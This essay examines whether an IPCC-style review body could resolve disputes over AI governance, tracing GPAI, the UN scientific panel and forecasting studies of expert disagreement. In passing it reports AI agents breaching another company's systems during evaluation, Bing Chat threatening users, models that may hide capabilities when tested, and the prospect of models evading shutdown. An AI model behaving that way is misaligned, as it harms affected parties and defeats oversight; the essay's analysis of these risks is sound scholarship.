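# Could a policy-neutral scientific review body settle disagreement over how to govern AI?

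## What would a scientific review body for AI be, and where did the idea come from?

A scientific review body is a standing group of experts that assesses existing research on a subject for policymakers. The experts review published studies rather than run their own, and judge how strong the evidence is. They then write a scientific assessment, which sets out what researchers know, how sure they are and where they differ. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). One of its recent assessments had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, as Ho, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

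Since 2018, governments, researchers and company executives have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. Most of the proposals start from the observation that people want very different rules for AI and have no agreed body of evidence to argue from. Proponents argue that experts could supply one if they stayed policy-neutral, meaning that they informed policy choices without recommending any. UN texts call this "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Two such bodies now exist: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) and the group, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report).

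### What a review body leaves to others

Suppose researchers suspect that a new AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would test the model. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, would write an agreed method for such tests so that laboratories could compare their results. A regulator could forbid the company to sell the model until it passed, and fine the company for selling it anyway. Diplomats in a political forum would debate whether all their countries should adopt the same rule. The experts on a review body would only read the test results and other research, then report whether the danger was real and how confident anyone could be about it.

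Several of the proposals deliberately separate these jobs. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international institutions might perform for AI, and assigned building expert consensus to one institution and setting standards and monitoring compliance to another. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) makes separate recommendations for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards. Suleyman (2023) explained the reason most plainly in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, arguing that a body that stays out of primary research and policy proposals avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. One such conflict is that someone who has written a rule has a motive to interpret the evidence in its favour.

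Because of this separation, a review body cannot make a company open its models to inspection or make a minister read its report. The separation is not always clear. The Advisory Body also wanted its panel to report on "significant gaps in the governance landscape", and calling something a gap suggests that somebody should fill it.

### Five things people can disagree about

People who disagree about AI policy may disagree about facts, forecasts, values, interests or framing, and a single dispute can involve all five. One example is the dispute over whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and alter it.

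Part of the dispute is about present facts, such as whether a hobbyist can strip out the safeguards that the developer trained into a downloaded model. Researchers can test this. Another part is about forecasts, such as whether the free models of two years from now will be good enough at biology or hacking to make those missing safeguards matter. Nobody can observe the answer yet, and people who agree on every present fact may still make different forecasts.

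People who agree on the odds can still disagree about policy because their values differ. Two people might both accept that publishing a model's weights carries a small chance of a terrible attack and a near certainty of helping thousands of researchers. They could still disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk without either being wrong about the facts.

Interests are what people stand to gain or lose. A company that sells access to a closed model loses customers when a rival gives a comparable one away, while a start-up that builds on free models gains. An interest cannot be true or false the way a claim can, but it often explains why someone refuses to give up a claim.

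Framing means choosing what the problem is before anyone weighs evidence. Publishing a model's weights looks like a security failure if the problem is how to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but like a solution if the problem is how to stop a handful of firms from controlling the technology. Each side can then collect good evidence on its own question.

The Advisory Body met this problem when it considered open and closed AI. It observed that companies often cite safety as their reason for withholding details of their systems, and that corporate interests often influence the definition of "open-source AI". It wanted the proposed scientific panel to coordinate work on a better definition that recognises degrees of openness. Experts may be well suited to that work, but it differs from reviewing studies because whoever defines openness also decides which models a later rule will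 cover.

### Three tests of a review body

The standard way to tell a good review body from a bad one comes from David Cash and colleagues, who in 2003 published a study of how scientific knowledge reaches decision-makers. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on warning the public about eruptions. Their tests are credibility, relevance and legitimacy, for which *From regional climate models to usable information* gives working definitions. Information is credible if it meets the scientific community's own standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is relevant (Cash and colleagues wrote "salient") if it meets decision-makers' needs. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was fair and unbiased and took account of the values, interests and concerns of people with a stake in the matter.

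Information has to pass all three tests, but a body's work can easily pass one and fail another. A panel of senior researchers drawn from three Californian companies might produce excellent science, but an official in Nairobi would still have good reason to distrust it. A panel with one delegate from each UN member state would represent more countries, but few of the delegates might understand how the models work. A careful, fair report on models that everyone stopped using last year would be of little use to a legislator voting this month. Ho and colleagues saw a particular conflict between legitimacy and credibility in AI, where the risks are so uncertain and controversial that broad representation may make it harder for a body to overcome the scientific difficulties and reach a meaningful consensus.

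### The Franco-Canadian plan

The idea entered international politics through the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In June 2018, while Canada held the G7 presidency, Canada and France called for an "international study group" on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a group of experts from government, science, industry and civil society who would work independently and analyse the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information needed to understand AI. The two governments felt they lacked foresight and a means of coordinating their responses.

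By December the study group had become the International Panel on AI, with a broader job. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". It would write reports at its members' request, and its analysis would guide policy. The following May, a declaration set out values to which participants would have to commit. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists ten of them, including human rights, innovation and growth, and the protection of democratic values and institutions. This commitment settled several questions of value and framing before any expert had met, although many people would gladly make it. It is hard to see how China could have joined on those terms.

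Germany, Italy, Japan, India, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union expressed interest, but the United States held out. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and would duplicate work at the OECD, an organisation of advanced economies that had already produced AI principles (Simonite, 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*). In the same article, Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model of using AI to control the population. O wanted the body because it might lead to rules, and Parker opposed it for much the same reason, so they were not arguing about evidence.

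The project continued under a new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes the change to the first Trump administration, which wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. If so, the concession was made before the United States joined, because the new name was already in use in January 2020 and the country joined only that spring. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), the White House said it was joining because authoritarian governments, above all China's, were using AI against people's rights. Brookings adds that the United States hoped to shape the new body and build a coalition to isolate China.

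GPAI grew from 15 members to 29, but it never became an IPCC for AI. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but several governments, including the American one, insisted from the start that they would make policy themselves and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. According to Brookings, this confusion frustrated the experts and led to few useful results. Member countries also felt little ownership of the work, which was overseen by two centres in Montreal and Paris, and unstable funding drove staff away. In July 2024 GPAI merged into the OECD's AI work, in a partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024). Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) describes weak American support and little Chinese involvement throughout, so the two main sources of AI technology never really backed GPAI.

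The first attempt was not a policy-neutral review, so we can learn little from it about whether one can work. It does show how easily a plan to study AI can become an effort to steer it.

### The proposals of 2023

Interest revived after large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made AI a higher political priority. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven that included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlined a "Commission on Frontier AI", where "frontier AI" meant the most capable systems of the day. They wanted to address disagreement among experts, who were divided even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. They argued that states would struggle to act together without some shared account of where the technology was heading, and that some dangers might require action before they appeared.

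They acknowledged that the IPCC could draw on an established science, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, which would leave the Commission's experts less protected against political pressure. The Commission might therefore have to stimulate research as well as review it, by holding workshops, publishing research agendas and writing a common conceptual framework. They thought the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a Commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that smaller, less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change.

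Three months later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the case much more confidently in the Financial Times. They wrote that before anyone rushed into "over-regulating", someone had to address "lawmakers' basic lack of understanding" of what AI is and how fast it moves. They wanted a panel to report which models exist, what they can do, who is deploying them and where they might be in three years. These are all questions of fact or forecast. The article doesn't discuss what to do when lawmakers understand the technology well but want different things from it, and its worry about over-regulation is itself a policy view.

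Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, on 27 October 2023. They called for a body without regulatory or policymaking authority that would cover only safety and security, leaving other issues to other forums. Two of the seven authors, Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were then running AI companies. Under the heading "Impartial", they asked that the panel respect and protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. The request is practical because those companies hold much of the best evidence, but it also means that the panel would depend on the goodwill of the firms it assessed.

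The authors timed their proposal for the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in early November. There, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that like-minded governments had agreed to set up an international advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The Safety Report grew out of that summit.

The proposal by Suleyman and colleagues quickly drew objections. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, repeats critics' complaints that IPCC scientists feel pressure to conform and that governments can stack the author teams with people who share their politics. The Institute also feared that a panel set up to evaluate AI might end up approving models before they reached the market. Nothing in the proposal suggested this, and Suleyman and colleagues had explicitly ruled out regulatory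 powers. But after GPAI, the general suspicion that such a body will drift from its original purpose had some basis.

### The United Nations takes it up

Meanwhile, in October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. In its final report, in September 2024, the body identified a different problem for a scientific panel to address. It said AI produces so much information that people struggle to tell hype from reality, and that this confusion favours the big AI companies over policymakers, civil society and the public. Fundamental research had also moved into those companies, partly because computing power is so expensive, and the body worried that financial interests would steer it. It argued that a scientific panel would narrow the gap between what the companies know and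 what everyone else knows.

The Advisory Body also cared about exclusion. It looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none of them. Its panel therefore differed from the one Suleyman and colleagues had in mind. Members would come from every region, and they would study what AI could do for health care, farming or education as well as what might go wrong. International law, including human rights law, would help define which risks counted. A panel on safety and a panel on AI as a whole could each review its evidence faultlessly and still leave governments with different ideas of what the problem is.

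Guterres had sought a stronger governing body, similar to the UN's nuclear watchdog, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*. The Advisory Body said only that states might have to consider an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew more serious. It was easier to agree on a panel that could not compel anyone. Within days of the report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology that included the panel, according to the United Nations.

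Working out the details took almost another year. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the UN panel by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate political forum where the panel presents its annual report and governments discuss how to cooperate.

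## Do rival proposals for governing AI rest on evidence or on contested positions?

The case for a review body starts from an explanation of why people cannot agree on how to govern AI. Its proponents rarely spell the explanation out in full, but it has four steps:

1. Proposals for governing AI differ widely.
2. Each proposal depends on contested positions, meaning claims that informed people reject.
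3. People have no shared body of evidence with which to judge those claims.
4. A trusted review of the evidence would therefore bring the proposals closer together.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion follows only if evidence can test the disputed claims and someone has done the research that a review would draw on.

### Who makes the argument

Rishi Bommasani (2025), a Stanford researcher, observed in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that governments agree that AI policy matters but approach it differently, with mandatory requirements in the European Union and voluntary frameworks in the United States. Researchers produce plenty of evidence. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025. Bommasani thought the Safety Report did the best job of synthesizing such evidence. But AI researchers had no established process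 for reaching a consensus that policymakers could use, and Bommasani wanted NeurIPS to provide one.

Bommasani limited the claim to topics that depend on scientific expertise, such as which tests of a model to trust, and left out questions that depend on ideology, such as whether it is good to regulate AI now. Much of the public argument over AI policy is about that last question.

In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described contradictory rules, "divergent regulatory philosophies" and a lack of comparable standards for evaluating AI, but said there was still time to establish shared standards of evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's complaint that governments are making major decisions with "often conflicting sources of evidence". At the launch, according to a United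 Nations transcript, the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, said she hoped the report would bring member countries back to the same reality. Shared standards would help when two laboratories test the same model and get different results, but it is less clear how they would help two governments with different regulatory philosophies.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* predicts more cautiously that the panel could give governments a shared basis of evidence, but only if it can balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

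### How far apart governments are

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, listed 15 measures that would help governments learn about the risks of AI, such as making developers register their models or report incidents. They checked how many of them seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. Canada and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a national AI institute. The measures are fairly modest, and all seven governments had access to the same published research.

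American policy on AI has also changed over time. Bommasani compared what two vice presidents said at international AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity. In 2025 J.D. Vance announced, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." The election between the two speeches explains the change much better than any research finding from those 15 months. This is a problem for the diagnosis that missing evidence causes disagreement over AI policy, because it did not cause this large one.

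### What six proposals assume

The most restrictive proposal is an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Supporters of the ban have to believe that superintelligence is feasible and that humans might lose control of it.

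They can find some support in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel found that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

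A halt also has to be enforceable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks at international proposals for pauses, treaties and limits on compute, the computing power developers use to train a model. It concludes that they all depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules during training.

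Licensing would let development continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that comes close to this. Above a set amount of training compute, developers would have to submit to rigorous oversight, with audits of their models, information security and management. The threshold rests on the assumption that compute is a reasonable guide to danger, which researchers dispute. Bommasani reports that some think compute thresholds work if governments design them well, some think they are such a poor guide that governments should avoid them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

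The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones, such as software that screens job applicants. This assumes that officials can tell in advance which uses are dangerous. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but Bommasani points out that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

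Some proposals require only transparency. SB 53, a California law from September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Supporters of such rules assume that companies would otherwise keep important information about their models to themselves.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, would rather prepare society for AI than restrict it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they forecast that AI will change the economy over decades, because companies, laws and habits change slowly. They recommend building resilience through measures, such as better cyber defence, that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power.

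Finally, the US federal government wants to limit states' power to regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would hold American companies back. However, *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy reports, found that state policymakers consistently described AI as bringing great benefits, gave industry voices disproportionate weight and barely considered slowing its adoption.

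| Proposal | Main factual or forecast claim | Main value claim | What evidence exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt on superintelligence | Developers could build AI that nobody can control | Avoiding a possible catastrophe is worth giving up large benefits | Real and laboratory cases of AI violating instructions, but no agreed forecast of severe loss of control (UN panel); enforcement technology is not ready (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |
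| Licensing of frontier models | Training compute identifies the dangerous models, and audits can find the dangers | Public safety justifies supervising what companies may build | Regulators can measure compute reliably, but experts disagree on how well it predicts risk (Bommasani) |
| EU risk-based law | Officials can identify dangerous uses in advance, and legal duties make them safer | Protecting people's rights is worth slower or costlier adoption | Growing evidence that badly designed AI discriminates; little evidence on how well governance measures work (UN panel) |
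| Transparency and incident reporting | Companies hold important safety information that they would not volunteer | The public's need to know outweighs secrecy and paperwork | Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share (UN panel); the benefits of compulsory reporting are less certain |
| Resilience instead of restriction | AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt | Open access and dispersed power are worth some added risk | Capabilities are growing fast, while studies of the effect on jobs conflict (UN panel) |
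| Federal limits on state laws | Differing state laws slow innovation enough to matter | National competitiveness outweighs a state's freedom to protect its residents | Companies do face differing rules; Ho and colleagues listed the effect of regulation on innovation as a subject for experts to assess |

Every one of these proposals depends on some claim that informed people reject, but most also rest on decent evidence that a problem exists. The evidence that their remedies would work is much weaker. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Yet the choice between a licence and a reporting rule depends heavily on what each would achieve.

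The same finding can also support rival proposals. The UN panel reports that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. A supporter of a halt will take this as a reason to stop development, a supporter of licensing will take it as a reason to inspect models, and someone who favours resilience can argue from it that society should stop relying on models to behave well.

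The disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and the supporters of a halt looks more open to evidence, because they make different forecasts, though it's hard to say what evidence would settle it. In July 2026 the UN panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both figures, since their forecast is about how quickly the rest of society changes.

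Evidence on that question is mixed. According to the UN panel, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel thinks different institutions may explain the difference. If so, the two findings are compatible, and neither can be used to predict what will happen in a third country.

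The value claims are even harder for a review to assess. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which presents an AI-powered tool for comparing policies, asks whether value-neutral policy analysis is possible. Its answer is to make the value choices visible so that people can contest them. That could be useful even if it changes nobody's mind, because officials who find that they disagree only about values can stop arguing about the risks.

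### The evidence dilemma

Governments that wait until the disputed facts are clear may act too late, but if they act early, on weak evidence, they may pass a useless or harmful rule. The Safety Report and the UN panel both call this the evidence dilemma.

On biological weapons, for example, the UN panel says studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop a dangerous biological agent. It also says the true extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. A government that restricts models now might hamper a lot of useful biology for very little safety, but if it waits for conclusive proof, an attack could happen first.

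Waiting may not even produce better evidence. The panel explains that AI models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so these tests cannot distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models may have memorised the answers during training. Some can recognise that they are being tested and might hide what they can do. A regulator who waits a year could have less reliable tests of more capable models. The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release.

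How long it makes sense to wait depends on which mistakes people can undo. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be pointless, but a company cannot get back model weights it has published. Delay also has drawbacks. The panel notes that developers in the global South have used models with published weights for crop-yield prediction and medical imaging.

At the launch of the panel's report, Guterres told governments, "do not wait." The dilemma does not justify this advice by itself, because it includes the danger of acting too soon. Guterres was adding a judgement that acting too late would be worse.

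### Should policy wait for evidence?

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes basing policy on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the public comments that American regulators receive, notes that two administrations with sharply different views of regulation both told agencies to do this. People disagree about how much evidence a rule needs and whether the government may compel companies to provide it.

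In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote from the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard to justify "highly committal policy". They called for research on marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If a chatbot gives a criminal only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot achieves little. They also called for a blueprint of suitable policies for different conditions. Writing alone in 2025, Bommasani acknowledged that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but thought it better to pursue them aggressively than to make important policy without scientists.

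This is a sensible position in many ways. A demanding rule based on a mistaken forecast can do harm, and it may be hard to remove once companies have organised themselves around it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic risks from large models. He called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper and colleagues replied that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks. The evidence is biased partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it.

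Another reason is that some harms are easier to measure than others. A developer can readily find a model's openly prejudiced statements and train them away, but the model may keep making subtler associations that researchers struggle to detect. There is no data on harms that have never occurred. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth.

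Casper and colleagues also argue that industry has an interest in prolonging uncertainty. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades insisting that the science was not settled. Casper and colleagues place a 1965 statement on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate change beside a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that five of the letter's authors had ties to AI companies that the letter did not disclose. A note added to the letter in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were.

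The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so by 1965 the industry was resisting strong evidence. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may ask for evidence in the same words, but experts still dispute the evidence for that risk. The undisclosed interests are a good reason to read the article more carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

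In the better part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because documents, outside assessments and incident reports would supply the missing evidence. On this view, a government that waits for more evidence of incidents before requiring incident reports is putting off the rule that would produce that evidence.

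That argument is hard to answer, but Bommasani's side has some replies. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making developers register large models "practically negligible" without offering any measurement of it. If there is rarely evidence that governance measures work, process rules should require such evidence too. Companies' reports about themselves may also repeat the bias that Casper and colleagues complain of, which is presumably why their list includes independent assessments and whistleblower protections.

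Companies may also worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They may be a little optimistic, since people can draw broader conclusions from one alarming incident than the evidence supports.

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though it did not specify what regulators should do about them. Both sides want more information about AI and accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay the strictest rules. Their main practical disagreement is over whether governments should compel companies to provide that information now.

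The rival proposals disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. *Regulating AI* describes a precautionary approach in which the people promoting a technology would have to show that its benefits justify its spread. Others want proof of harm before any restriction, which puts the burden on the people who want to restrict the technology. Research can show whether someone has met the burden of proof, but not who should carry it.

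People can partly get around this problem with an if-then protocol, in which they agree in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. Bommasani includes these protocols among the methods that might help researchers reach consensus. A sceptic who thinks a dangerous capability is 20 years away and a pessimist who expects it next spring could both accept a rule that takes effect when a model passes a given test. They would still have to agree on the test and trust it to give warning in time.

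### Missing reviews and missing research

The claim that no shared body of evidence exists is weaker now than it was in 2023, because two international bodies review the research and governments can read their reports. But much of the research itself is still scarce. The UN panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and economy-wide productivity, the danger of biological misuse, and the effectiveness of governance measures. A review body can point out these gaps and encourage others to fill them, but it cannot review studies that nobody has done. Some of the necessary data belongs to companies that have not shared it.

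Where the research does exist, a review could settle some useful questions, perhaps including how well training compute predicts danger and which tests of a model are reliable. The answers would improve a licensing scheme or a reporting rule, but would probably be less help in deciding whether a country should have either. Bommasani accepts that even if scientists agreed on the best tests, how much a law should demand of developers would depend on factors beyond science.

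Ressa gave more hopeful evidence at the launch in July, saying that the UN panel's 40 members, from 37 countries and many disciplines, had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. This suggests that national differences need not prevent experts from agreeing on facts. But Ressa also described the report as the minimum they could all accept, and they did not have to agree on a single policy.

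Their agreement did not satisfy everyone. Two weeks later, Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI left out the people who design and train it, and would carry that omission into policy. More data about AI would not answer this objection, because it is about how the panel framed the subject.

The diagnosis is therefore right that the proposals diverge and that each depends on contested positions. It is only partly right about the missing evidence, because new research is now often scarcer than reviews of existing research. Its weakest inference is that a trusted review would bring the proposals together. A review could do so where people disagree about a fact that has been studied, provided that they change their minds when they see the evidence. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people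 do. There is much less reason to expect a review to produce agreement where people disagree about the distant future, the burden of proof or how much safety is worth.

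## When people disagree about AI, how much of the gap can evidence close?

Some researchers have brought together people who disagree about AI and recorded whether they changed their minds. Others have asked one group of people for new forecasts as the technology improved. The results so far suggest that opponents can understand each other well and often have similar expectations for the next few years, but still disagree widely about the long-term danger.

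### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It matched specialists against "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The two groups had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

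Critics suggested that the participants had not spent long enough on the arguments, or had not heard them from people who could make them well. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

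Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Even this slight convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk.

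Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When asked for the other side's best arguments, participants mostly gave the ones that side would have chosen. Concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Sceptics could explain that AI was improving quickly and that nobody knew how to make it reliably pursue human aims.

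The sceptics and the concerned participants started with different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. It is hard to think of a test on a current model that would show which view is the better guide.

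Much of the disagreement was also about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or a huge fall in population or well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

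The project had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so officials with milder views might move further. It also mainly tested argument, since little new evidence appeared in its eight weeks. Scholars who work with their rivals on research they can carry out report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had done this, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. Few abandoned their theory, but some learned when their own idea held and when their rival's did.

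### The search for cruxes

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. They and the researchers proposed about 250 ideas, and the group made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030.

The most helpful question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluation organisation would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or roughly one percentage point out of 23.

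Several popular topics explained even less of the disagreement about catastrophe, though they may matter for AI policy. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all on learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the US government had made developers test their models before release.

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics cared more about what superforecasters would think. A review body may therefore struggle to settle the matter, because each camp may believe a finding only if it already trusts the people who wrote it.

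The Institute has kept looking for better questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method in which experts map how the answer to one question would change the odds on the next. The 5% is the most that one group found in 2023, and another question may close more of the gap.

### What the numbers refer to

Since 2025 the Institute has surveyed a much larger group that includes AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project as a way to find out what these groups believe about AI and why.

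Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a smaller kind of harm, in which AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. In a survey of the panel from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

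Estimates fall sharply when the harm is larger. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict this, because its experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But MIT's definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. MIT also averaged its experts' answers, and a few very high estimates can raise an average well above the median. A minister who saw only the headline percentages might think the experts were bitterly divided, when many of them could accept both sets of figures. A review body could clear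 up this sort of disagreement without new research.

The wording of a question can mislead the researchers too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after a commentator pointed out that one question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge events, rather than how likely the events were. The discussion under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

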